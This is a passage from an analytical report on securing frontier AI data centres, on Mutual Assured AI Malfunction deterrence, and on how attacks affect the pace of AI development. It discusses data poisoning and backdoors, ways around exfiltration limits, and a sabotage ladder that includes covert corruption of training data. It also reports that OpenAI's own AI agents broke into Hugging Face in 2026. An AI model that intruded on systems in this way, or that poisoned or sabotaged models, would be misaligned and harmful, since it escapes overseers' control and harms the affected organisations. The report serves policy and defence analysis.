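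A limit of 100 kilobytes a second on outgoing data is ample for people reading the model's answers, since it allows about 25,000 tokens of text a second. Automated research could need far more. If 10,000 copies of the model each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce about 2 megabytes a second, 20 times the limit. Raising the limit to that rate would let an attacker copy the weights in under 12 days.

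Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the control works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. They suggest keeping more of the work inside, removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave, or sending out only a plan for weaker models to carry out. If developers remove the reasoning, any monitor that reads it must also run inside the enclave. RAND's experts had already disagreed about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

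### Disconnecting from the internet

Isolating an AI system from the internet blocks several common attacks. Outsiders can't reach the server to flood it with traffic or log in from abroad with a stolen key. A poisoned package like LiteLLM's might still get in with other software, but it couldn't send login keys to a remote server. An agent with no live web access can't pick up a new prompt injection there, although it might still find one in stored files.

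Isolated networks can still be entered, and RAND includes digital access to them among its 38 routes. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and is widely thought to have arrived on a removable drive. An employee with legitimate access may not need to break in. Employees can also remember ideas and share them elsewhere. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 routes to the techniques that improve AI systems, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of these techniques. Neither an air gap nor a limit on outgoing data would prevent that.

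Suppliers also remain a danger. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that American technology companies buy circuit boards, optical parts and liquid-cooling equipment from China. A timer could trigger a hidden fault in a cooling controller without a network connection.

Training data is even harder to keep out, because developers need it. Under the SL5 standard, all outside data stays in a separate area until automated checks clear it, and people review what the checks flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best checks available are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. If 250 documents can plant a backdoor, an attacker who supplies 25,000 can defeat a check that catches 99% of them. The check might also miss data that looks harmless until the developer mixes it with other data.

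An isolated data centre still needs electricity, and usually water, from outside. The American Security Project describes how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. In 2023 Iranian hackers forced a water authority in Pennsylvania to run its system by hand. Neither case is known to have affected an AI data centre, but many water systems use the same kinds of controller. The SL5 standard leaves open how to isolate the power and cooling that secure areas share.

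Isolation slows some defensive work. Someone has to bring in, screen and test each software patch and get it signed, and the known flaw stays open in the meantime. The flaw is harder to reach from outside, but an insider or malicious software already on the network can use it. Outside safety testers can no longer send questions to the model over the internet, so they would have to work on site under escort or rely on tests that the developer runs for them. Alarms such as OpenAI's would have to reach staff on duty inside the secure areas, where phones aren't allowed.

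The greatest limitation of isolation is that the model can't serve the public. RAND exempts weights in production use from full isolation, and says developers need more research before they can offer models to customers at SL5. The SL5 standard covers development and internal use. A developer that sells access to a model therefore has to keep a copy on connected servers with weaker protection. Isolation is most useful for a model that a company keeps to itself, perhaps because the model is too dangerous to release.

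Preventing theft can also conflict with surviving an attack. Keeping fewer copies of the weights gives thieves fewer targets, but Amazon's customers in Bahrain lost whatever they had stored only there. The SL5 standard allows encrypted drives to carry weights between enclaves, so a company could keep a spare copy at a second secure site. Thiergart and colleagues also mention chips that erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. An attacker who can't steal a model might deliberately trigger this erasure, and a company with a spare copy would then lose hours of work rather than the whole model.

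### Where developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to attacks by capable states. It also recounts a report that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model in limited release. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, so this doesn't prove that the weights were badly protected. But SL3 is supposed to control access such as a contractor's login.

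Companies' public promises have been less ambitious. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report, wrote that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for comparable models. Companies have revised their policies repeatedly, so these examples may be out of date. Nevo blames competition, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals don't do the same. He adds that companies bear only part of the harm. For example, if a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in a war, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime.

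No developer is known to have reached SL5, which RAND considered impossible in 2024. According to MATS, Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centres with leading developers and testing how an air gap affects researchers' productivity. Those trials should help show which of RAND's experts were right about the costs.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It analyses threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The programme for a NIST workshop that month included talks on the SL5 standard and on a separate RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published a specification for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security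 requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. Following any of these is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI security are far less specific than these standards about what a company must do. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under a voluntary code of practice, these developers should plan for attackers including insiders and non-state outsiders, a standard close to SL3.

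Article 15 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must resist tampering, including data poisoning, and cope with faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. The first hospital lacked this kind of fallback, although an agent that orders supplies probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer or modification, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. Developers must also report certain serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company could lose its best model to a foreign state without having to report it under that rule. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows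 California's law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Theft of weights | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 | Covered | Covered in general terms |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Partly covered | Covered |
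| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Covered for unreleased models | Tampering with unreleased weights, but not outages |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| US critical infrastructure status for AI | Proposed | Could be covered | Main purpose |

The American proposals would do most to address outages. The federal government recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, each with a lead agency. The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the 17th. It points out that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to them, and that most physical intrusions do not have to be reported. In *The Invisible Backbone*, the American advocacy group ARI proposes also including model developers and chip makers in the new sector. Its main concern is that many services depend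 on a few models, so one compromised model could affect all of them.

A designation would give the sector a lead agency and channels for sharing warnings, but the agency might have little power to compel companies. ARI also asks Congress to authorise security baselines, which suggests that designation alone would not be enough.

The American Security Project estimates that closing the gaps by 2030 would cost at least another $2 billion for cyber and physical defences and at least another $500 billion for computing capacity, partly so that work can move elsewhere when a data centre fails. Companies are unlikely to leave that much capacity idle between emergencies. Unless a rule reserved it for outages, they could use it to train more powerful models, and it would then help little when a data centre failed.

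## Sabotage of rival AI projects as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival powers could deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because each could sabotage the others' projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. The much-debated proposal, published in March 2025, implies that some weaknesses in AI data centres are worth keeping, whereas security standards treat every weakness as something to fix.

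### The argument step by step

If a country is about to build a superintelligence, its rivals have two reasons to stop it. The country might use the system to invent weapons they can't counter or to disable their nuclear forces, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everybody. A promise of good behaviour wouldn't reassure them much, because nobody could enforce it once the system was built. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how a leading state might calm such fears, uses the word "trampling" for the outcome other governments dread, in which the leader uses its advantage to threaten their country's survival.

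The next premise is that rivals can stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They add that security at most laboratories is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that states will sabotage any AI project that seems about to give one state dominance. A government that expects this has less to gain from racing, so it holds back. If every government reasons this way, none may need to carry out the sabotage.

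Supporters of this kind of deterrence most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. This could turn a small lead into a huge one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States, and think it could steal American models if it fell further back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that six months could be decisive once AI systems are improving themselves.

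In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps rather than a sudden leap, and much sooner in some fields than in others. He also expects that discoveries will still take years to test and manufacture. If he is right, MAIM is mostly unnecessary, since no government would face a sudden emergency that justified an attack. But he concedes that perceptions matter as much as reality. A government that wrongly expected a sudden leap might attack anyway.

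### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, from quiet and narrow to open and broad.

| Step | What the attacker does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Learns what the rival is building and where | No damage, but the attacker knows what to target |
| Covert sabotage | Uses hackers or insiders to spoil training | A worse model, for reasons its developer may not understand |
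| Open cyberattack | Disables systems such as cooling or power | A stoppage until engineers repair them |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres | A long stoppage, with a serious risk of war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets unrelated to AI | Pressure on the government as well as the project |

Starting with the least forceful attacks gives the rival a chance to back down, and it suits an attacker who doesn't know how much force is necessary. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that a state might hire local criminals to cut a data centre's cables or, at the far extreme, explode a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across a continent.

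Several measures are meant to keep escalation from leading to war. States would tell one another in advance what would provoke them, and develop cyberattacks good enough to make missiles unnecessary. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also agree on inspections, perhaps carried out partly by AI, to distinguish a dangerous project from one that runs a chatbot.

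Covert sabotage may be one of the worst forms of attack for AI safety, even though it looks like the mildest. An open attack on a cooling system stops the AI, whereas corrupted training data leaves it running in an altered state, and neither the developer nor the saboteur can be sure how it will behave. Delaney notes that a state might get some of the benefit without sabotaging anything, by claiming to have planted a backdoor. The rival might then hesitate to use its own model for military work.

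### A prediction or a recommendation

It is not obvious whether Hendrycks and colleagues are predicting that states will behave this way or recommending it. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the two, and a defender of MAIM who commented below their article agreed that it could have been clearer. The commenter answered with both a factual claim, that large AI projects are already vulnerable, and a recommendation, that states should work to keep them vulnerable.

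Delaney tested the prediction by splitting it into three claims. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gave a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%, so someone can find each step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion. The figures are one person's judgement, and he acknowledged that the claims affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

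The recommendation depends on what else governments might do. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four possible futures, one of which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They rate the risks in each as follows:

| Possible future | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
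| American government project to get ahead | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt, so it's unsurprising that they rate a halt best. Their rating of sabotage is more informative. They think sabotage is less likely than an American race to end in loss of control, because it slows development, but just as likely to end in war.

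### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign governments have to judge this from a distance. A model trained to be better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, and its abilities may keep growing after training as people find new ways to use it.

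Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have drawn a line at a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on its own. They also deny that a line must be exact. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weaker evidence for inexact lines than it seems, because rivals may have had no good reason to attack the grid, while a country close to superintelligence would have an excellent reason to keep going.

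Even a clear line has to leave enough time to act. Barnett and Scher call the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level its breakout time. Deterrence by sabotage requires that

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{attack}} < t_{\text{breakout}}$$

Suppose a government needs eight weeks to notice that a rival has automated its research, four to decide what to do and two to carry out an attack, for a total of 14 weeks. If the rival needs six months to reach superintelligence, the attack comes about 12 weeks before it would get there. If the rival needs only six weeks, it finishes before the government notices. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this process at months to years, while MIRI thinks it might be too fast to catch. Such a process has never happened, and a government planning for it would probably want to set its threshold for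 sabotage much earlier.

MIRI proposes drawing the line at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. Such a line would also block a lot of harmless AI, and governments would have to accept that well before the danger was obvious.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that spies will often misjudge how advanced a rival's AI project is. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much, and satellites can't photograph it. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less computing than they expected. Rivals could also spread false information to make their projects look less advanced.

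A government that misses a real breakthrough may lose everything the theory says is at stake, while one that mistakes a national cloud computing scheme for a superintelligence project may start a war over it. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a spy agency watches 20 projects, one of which is dangerous, and has a 90% chance of flagging the dangerous project and a 10% chance of flagging each harmless one. It should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be false.

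Inspections would help states detect violations, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular because a state must detect a violation before it can credibly punish it, and detection requires inspections. To avoid the circularity, a state would have to threaten something other than the suspect project, which looks a lot like blackmail.

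In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They have a point, since a frightened government could attack even if no one had adopted MAIM. But a government that has prepared its sabotage in advance can act on a false alarm much sooner, which leaves less time to correct the mistake.

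Arnold raises another problem with spying. A spy who can find out how far a rival has got can usually steal its methods too. The rival can't tell which the spy came to do, and may respond as if it were theft.

### Whether the threat is strong enough

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a country that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the consequences would outweigh the benefits of success. Sabotaging an AI project is mainly deterrence by denial, and MIRI doubts that it would be effective enough to deter a country. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they have a good chance of noticing interference and returning to a clean checkpoint. Data centres are also spread across many sites, with different equipment and owners. Rehman and colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit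 hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

How good the sabotage has to be depends on the prize. Let V be what a country expects to gain from winning, C what it loses if sabotage stops it, and p the chance that sabotage succeeds. On average, racing doesn't pay if

$$pC > (1-p)V, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{V}{V+C}$$

If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter a country. If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance has to be above 91%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the gain as world dominance, which makes it enormous and the threat they propose harder to rely on. The loss may also be small. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's account of the RAND critique, a country loses its project whether it obeys the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

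MIRI accepts, however, that a cautious government might not gamble a huge investment even when the odds favoured it. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can be useful without deterring anyone. A country that expects it must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If the country continues despite several warnings, others learn how determined it is. The attacker can then escalate to increase C, but that turns denial into punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

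The country under attack can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are wrong to judge MAIM as a system of retaliation. In their view, it works even when nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because the project stops either way. They are right about the delay, but the risk of war does depend on knowing who was responsible, because a country that blames the wrong rival may retaliate against a government that did nothing.

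Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect deterrence to delay AI development rather than stop it for good. They observe that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a race speeds both up, and that the extra time could go into safety research. But algorithms and chips would keep improving while the largest projects were stalled. Eventually a developer could go beyond today's best models without a huge data centre, leaving rivals no obvious target to sabotage.

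War games support the same conclusion. MIRI reports that in two games about advanced AI, the players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI had not yet seen a game in which hacking, or even missile strikes, stopped development. However, players can't know how well a real cyberattack would work, so the games mostly reflect what the participants and organisers believed.

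### What Stuxnet did to Iran

Iran's nuclear programme is a better test because the sabotage was real. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, was part of a campaign by the United States and Israel that neither has acknowledged. The centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The worm secretly changed the frequencies that controlled their motors, and machines began to break. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, Iranian scientists first blamed faulty equipment and poor design, and took months to discover the real cause.

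Sources disagree more about how much Stuxnet's damage mattered than about how large it was. RTÉ puts the loss at about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges and calls it catastrophic. MIRI puts it at 11% of the machines the worm could have hit. They may differ mainly because they counted different machines, since 1,000 is 11% of about 9,000. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that the worm failed if its makers wanted to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if they wanted a smaller setback that was hard to detect.

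The same institute later found that Stuxnet had delayed the plant in 2010 and helped slow its expansion but, as quoted by the Iran Times, "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of enriched uranium. The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won’t Work. Here’s Why* reports that the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. It also quotes Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, who concluded that the worm caused a temporary slowdown at best.

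Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, went further and suggested that the attack may have helped Iran on balance. According to Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*, part of her case is that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed, and that production rose the following year. She also called the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive. That applies to her own conclusion too, because the stockpile grew almost tenfold but nobody knows how much it would have grown without the attack.

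Iran responded by shutting down many groups of centrifuges for months, which probably limited the damage but also caused some of the lost production. An AI developer that suspected sabotage might similarly halt a sound training run to look for it, so even a weak attack could cause a long delay.

Stuxnet could not deter Iran while it stayed secret, because a government that blames faulty parts for the damage has no reason to change its policy. A more secret attack can do damage for longer, but it is less effective as a warning. The early warning attacks that Hendrycks and Khoja describe would have to be obvious enough for the rival to recognise, which would also make the damage easier to repair and a response more likely.

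Attacks on Iran's nuclear programme continued after the worm. An explosion in April 2021, widely attributed to Israel, cut the power at Natanz and damaged thousands of centrifuges. Iran then restricted international inspectors' access, so the sabotage left Iran's enemies knowing less about the programme. In June 2025 the United States bombed three nuclear sites. American officials estimated that this set the programme back about two years, but the estimate in a leaked intelligence assessment was a few months. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as a closer model for MAIM than the Cold War. If so, the model includes nearly every step of the ladder, and each attack delayed the programme without ending it.

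The comparison has limits. Iran couldn't sabotage an American nuclear programme in return, so the threat wasn't mutual. AI developers can also restore a damaged checkpoint from a backup, which isn't possible with a centrifuge. But a delay of a few months matters much more in AI, where the leader may be only a few months ahead.

### Why better security could weaken deterrence

Sabotage works as a deterrent only if it remains possible. Barnett and Scher say that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to spy on them and interfere. On RAND's scale, that is close to SL3, roughly the level of today's leading companies. Delaney lists opposing SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, among the policies that supporters of MAIM should adopt, but he doesn't say whether he supports MAIM himself.

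Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why strong cyber defence could be dangerous. A well-defended project, perhaps with many AIs constantly finding and fixing its flaws, might become almost impossible to hack. A rival that still wanted to stop it could then use only missiles. Cyberattacks may not be very reliable even now, since they note that few have had a large effect in wars between states with strong hackers. Repeated attacks become less reliable because each one shows the defender a flaw to fix. Barnett and Scher warn that rivals might eventually run out of ways to sabotage each other.

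Weak security also makes theft easier, since a state that can break in to sabotage a model can probably copy it too. The commenter who defended MAIM counted theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. But theft also gives a copy of a powerful model to a government that may be less careful with it, and it does nothing to slow development.

In principle, a developer could reduce the conflict by guarding the weights as SL5 requires and leaving its electricity supply exposed. A rival could then stop the project by interrupting its power or cooling, but could not steal or poison the model. However, few governments would knowingly leave an important power plant open to foreign hackers, and rivals would still need inspections to know when to act.

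Mazarr would give up the idea of mutual vulnerability and instead have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also hide, scatter and harden its own projects, while collecting as much intelligence as it could about China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise aims to survive whatever happens on the way to very capable AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. Strong defences reduce the temptation to strike first, but if both countries hide their projects, neither gets the clear view of the other that Mazarr also wants, and a promise not to race becomes harder to check.

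### The theory after the events of 2026

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's training run to prevent superintelligence. Deterrence may be working, nobody may have come close enough to provoke an attack, or a victim may have mistaken an attack for a hardware fault. Mazarr judged early in the year that neither Washington nor Beijing was thinking in these terms. He said American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay there, while Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

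The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf support the premise that such buildings are fragile, but they are poor evidence about deterrence because Iran struck during an open war.

Two other events illustrate the danger of misreading an attack. Hugging Face disclosed its July intrusion five days before OpenAI identified the agents behind it as its own. If states had been sabotaging each other's AI projects, a government might have had to decide within those five days whether a foreign power had attacked. Nobody has found evidence that an attack caused the November outages, but a government expecting sabotage might not have waited for an investigation.

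AI developers are also getting closer to the line that Hendrycks and colleagues drew. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, about when the SL5 task force hopes developers will be able to keep state hackers out. If both happen on time, automated research, the activity most likely to provoke sabotage, would begin just as hacking developers became much harder.

### When sabotage would reduce the danger

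Suppose a state cuts the power to a rival's automated research site for three months. It had warned for a year that it would do this if the rival removed people from the research, and it has stopped similar work at home. The rival's safety researchers can carry on with smaller models. Both governments let inspectors count the chips at their largest sites, so the rival knows how to avoid another attack. The danger probably falls, because both sides have slowed AI development without slowing the safety work.

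In the second version, the attacker keeps racing. It has never said what it objects to, and it spoils the rival's training data instead of cutting the power. The rival spends weeks working out what happened, then sends its safety team to help rebuild. It also moves its best chips to a secret site and bars outside testers as possible spies, so nobody outside can see what it is doing. When training resumes, the developers skip some checks to make up lost time, and they may still be using a model that the attacker altered. The rival is now more dangerous than it was before the attack.

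In the first version, the attacker has to restrain itself as well as its rival, which may be the hardest condition to meet. A state that is behind has a strong reason to use the delay to catch up. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to slow down if the United States did the same. Russia might be different because, as he points out, it can't compete in AI and so has less to lose from sabotage.

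A successful standoff would not make AI safe by itself. Barnett and Scher warn that countries that no longer feared each other might still rush to superintelligence for the money. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a long standoff could encourage governments to build AIs that seek power over their rivals, and that such systems may be harder to control. They note that a standoff would also give more time for safety research, and can't say which effect is larger.

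Barnett and Scher suggest that governments begin tracking AI chips early and agree not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines. Such an agreement is much easier to check while the chips are still in large, visible buildings. Once an attack, or the fear of one, has led a project to hide its chips, rivals can't confirm that the project has stopped, and its owner has good reason not to let them check.

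## How attacks and security work change the pace of development

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project wants to slow that project down. Most hackers only want money or data, but their attacks also slow the victim down, because it has to stop, investigate and rebuild. The effect on safety depends on which developers lose time and what their safety researchers do during the delay. The two small models below illustrate this with invented numbers, since nobody has measured most of the quantities in them.

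### Who loses time

Suppose the leading developer is L months ahead of its nearest rival. An attack, together with the repairs that follow, delays the leader by a months and the rival by b months. The new lead is

$$L_{\text{new}} = L - a + b$$

If the attack delays the leader by 3 months but doesn't delay its rival, a 6-month lead shrinks to 3 months. The leader can still spend those 3 months on caution, such as testing a new model for longer, without the rival overtaking it, but that is half the time it had before the attack.

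The table gives some other cases, for a leader that would otherwise reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and a rival that would reach it in month 18.

| Who loses time | Leader gets there | Rival gets there | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Leader, 3 months | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |
| Both, 3 months each | Month 15 | Month 21 | 6 months |
| Rival, 3 months | Month 12 | Month 21 | 9 months |
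| Leader, 8 months | Month 20 | Month 18 | Rival leads by 2 months |

An outage at a cloud provider that both companies use could delay both by three months. The lead would stay the same, and everyone else would have three more months to prepare. A very long delay to the leader alone delays the capability by less, because the rival gets there first. In the last row, the leader loses eight months, but the capability arrives only six months late. The attack has then mostly changed who builds the system, which makes the world safer only if the rival is more careful than the leader.

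A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it to be more cautious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual reason to expect that it won't. Two developers each choose whether to race. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each developer therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

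Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because racing makes a catastrophe more likely for the winner as well. Suppose this added danger lowers each side's payoff by 2 points when one developer races and by 3 when both do. A developer that races alone now gets 2 points, less than the 3 it gets if both hold back. But if the other side races, racing gives −1 and holding back gives −2. Each developer does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do. An attack could therefore do lasting harm even if the damage takes only a week to repair, because a victim that blames its rival stops expecting that rival to hold back.

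### When a halt gives safety research more time

The second model counts safety work. Suppose an attack halts work on new capabilities for d months, while safety work continues at a fraction f of its normal rate. The company then moves a share h of its safety staff to repairs for r months. Measured in months of the safety team's normal work, the amount gained before the dangerous capability arrives is

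$$G = f \times d - h \times r$$

With a two-week halt (d = 0.5), safety work at half speed (f = 0.5), and 30% of the safety staff on repairs for two months (h = 0.3, r = 2), the gain is 0.25 − 0.6, a loss of 0.35 months. Even if safety work had continued at full speed during the halt, the company would have lost 0.1 months. With safety work at half speed and the same repairs, the halt would have to last more than 1.2 months for safety research to gain. A short halt with a long clean-up therefore sets safety research back, and that is probably what most attackers cause.

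The value of f depends on spare chips and on whether safety researchers can use strong models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument, used by people who favour racing, that research on making AI behave as intended advances mainly when AI itself does, because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones and strong models can do some of the research. If so, a halt that also takes the newest models away from safety researchers gains very little. A commenter quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, used to think slowing down was pointless because a year's pause at GPT-2, an early language model, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers, and now thinks six extra months might be decisive. On that view, the best time to halt is when existing models are already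 good research assistants, provided the researchers can keep using them.

The formula is too pessimistic about repairs because it counts every hour spent on them as lost, but a monitor that engineers build after an intrusion may keep catching dangerous behaviour for years. It also leaves out rivals, which makes it too optimistic. If a rival reaches the capability first, the extra safety work may come too late, or a company other than the rival may have done it.

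### Two causes of OpenAI's pause

The best real case began when OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody had attacked OpenAI, so the case is better evidence of how security work affects the pace of development than of what an enemy could do.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed down, mainly because of the intrusion and evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was not involved in the intrusion.

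Some of the measures clearly have a single cause. Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI also shut down and encrypted the unreleased research model involved.

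The evidence about Astra triggered a commitment OpenAI had already made. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to pause development at the Critical level while it worked out further protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported in early August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

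The cause of the two largest measures is harder to establish. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In August he denied that any single event was decisive and pointed to signs of misalignment in several unreleased models.

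Astra's abilities would probably have caused some slowdown anyway, but the intrusion probably made it earlier and broader. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a person familiar with the matter says the intrusion began a wider change in how AI companies think about scaling safely. Companies had discussed such dangers for years, but it was much harder to put off responding to an actual break-in.

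### What the pause cost

OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to apply the second model, but some of its choices suggest a gain for safety. It moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, which should have raised f. It also moved many researchers and much computing power into alignment research and monitoring, and moving staff into safety makes h negative. If the transfers had enlarged the safety team by 10% for two months, and safety work had run at half speed during the two-week halt, the gain would have been 0.25 + 0.2, or 0.45 months.

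But the first restrictions applied to research clusters generally, so they presumably interrupted safety experiments too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that several senior safety staff had also recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, but it doesn't attribute their departures to the intrusion. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. If he is right, the pause also protected future safety work, which the formula doesn't count.

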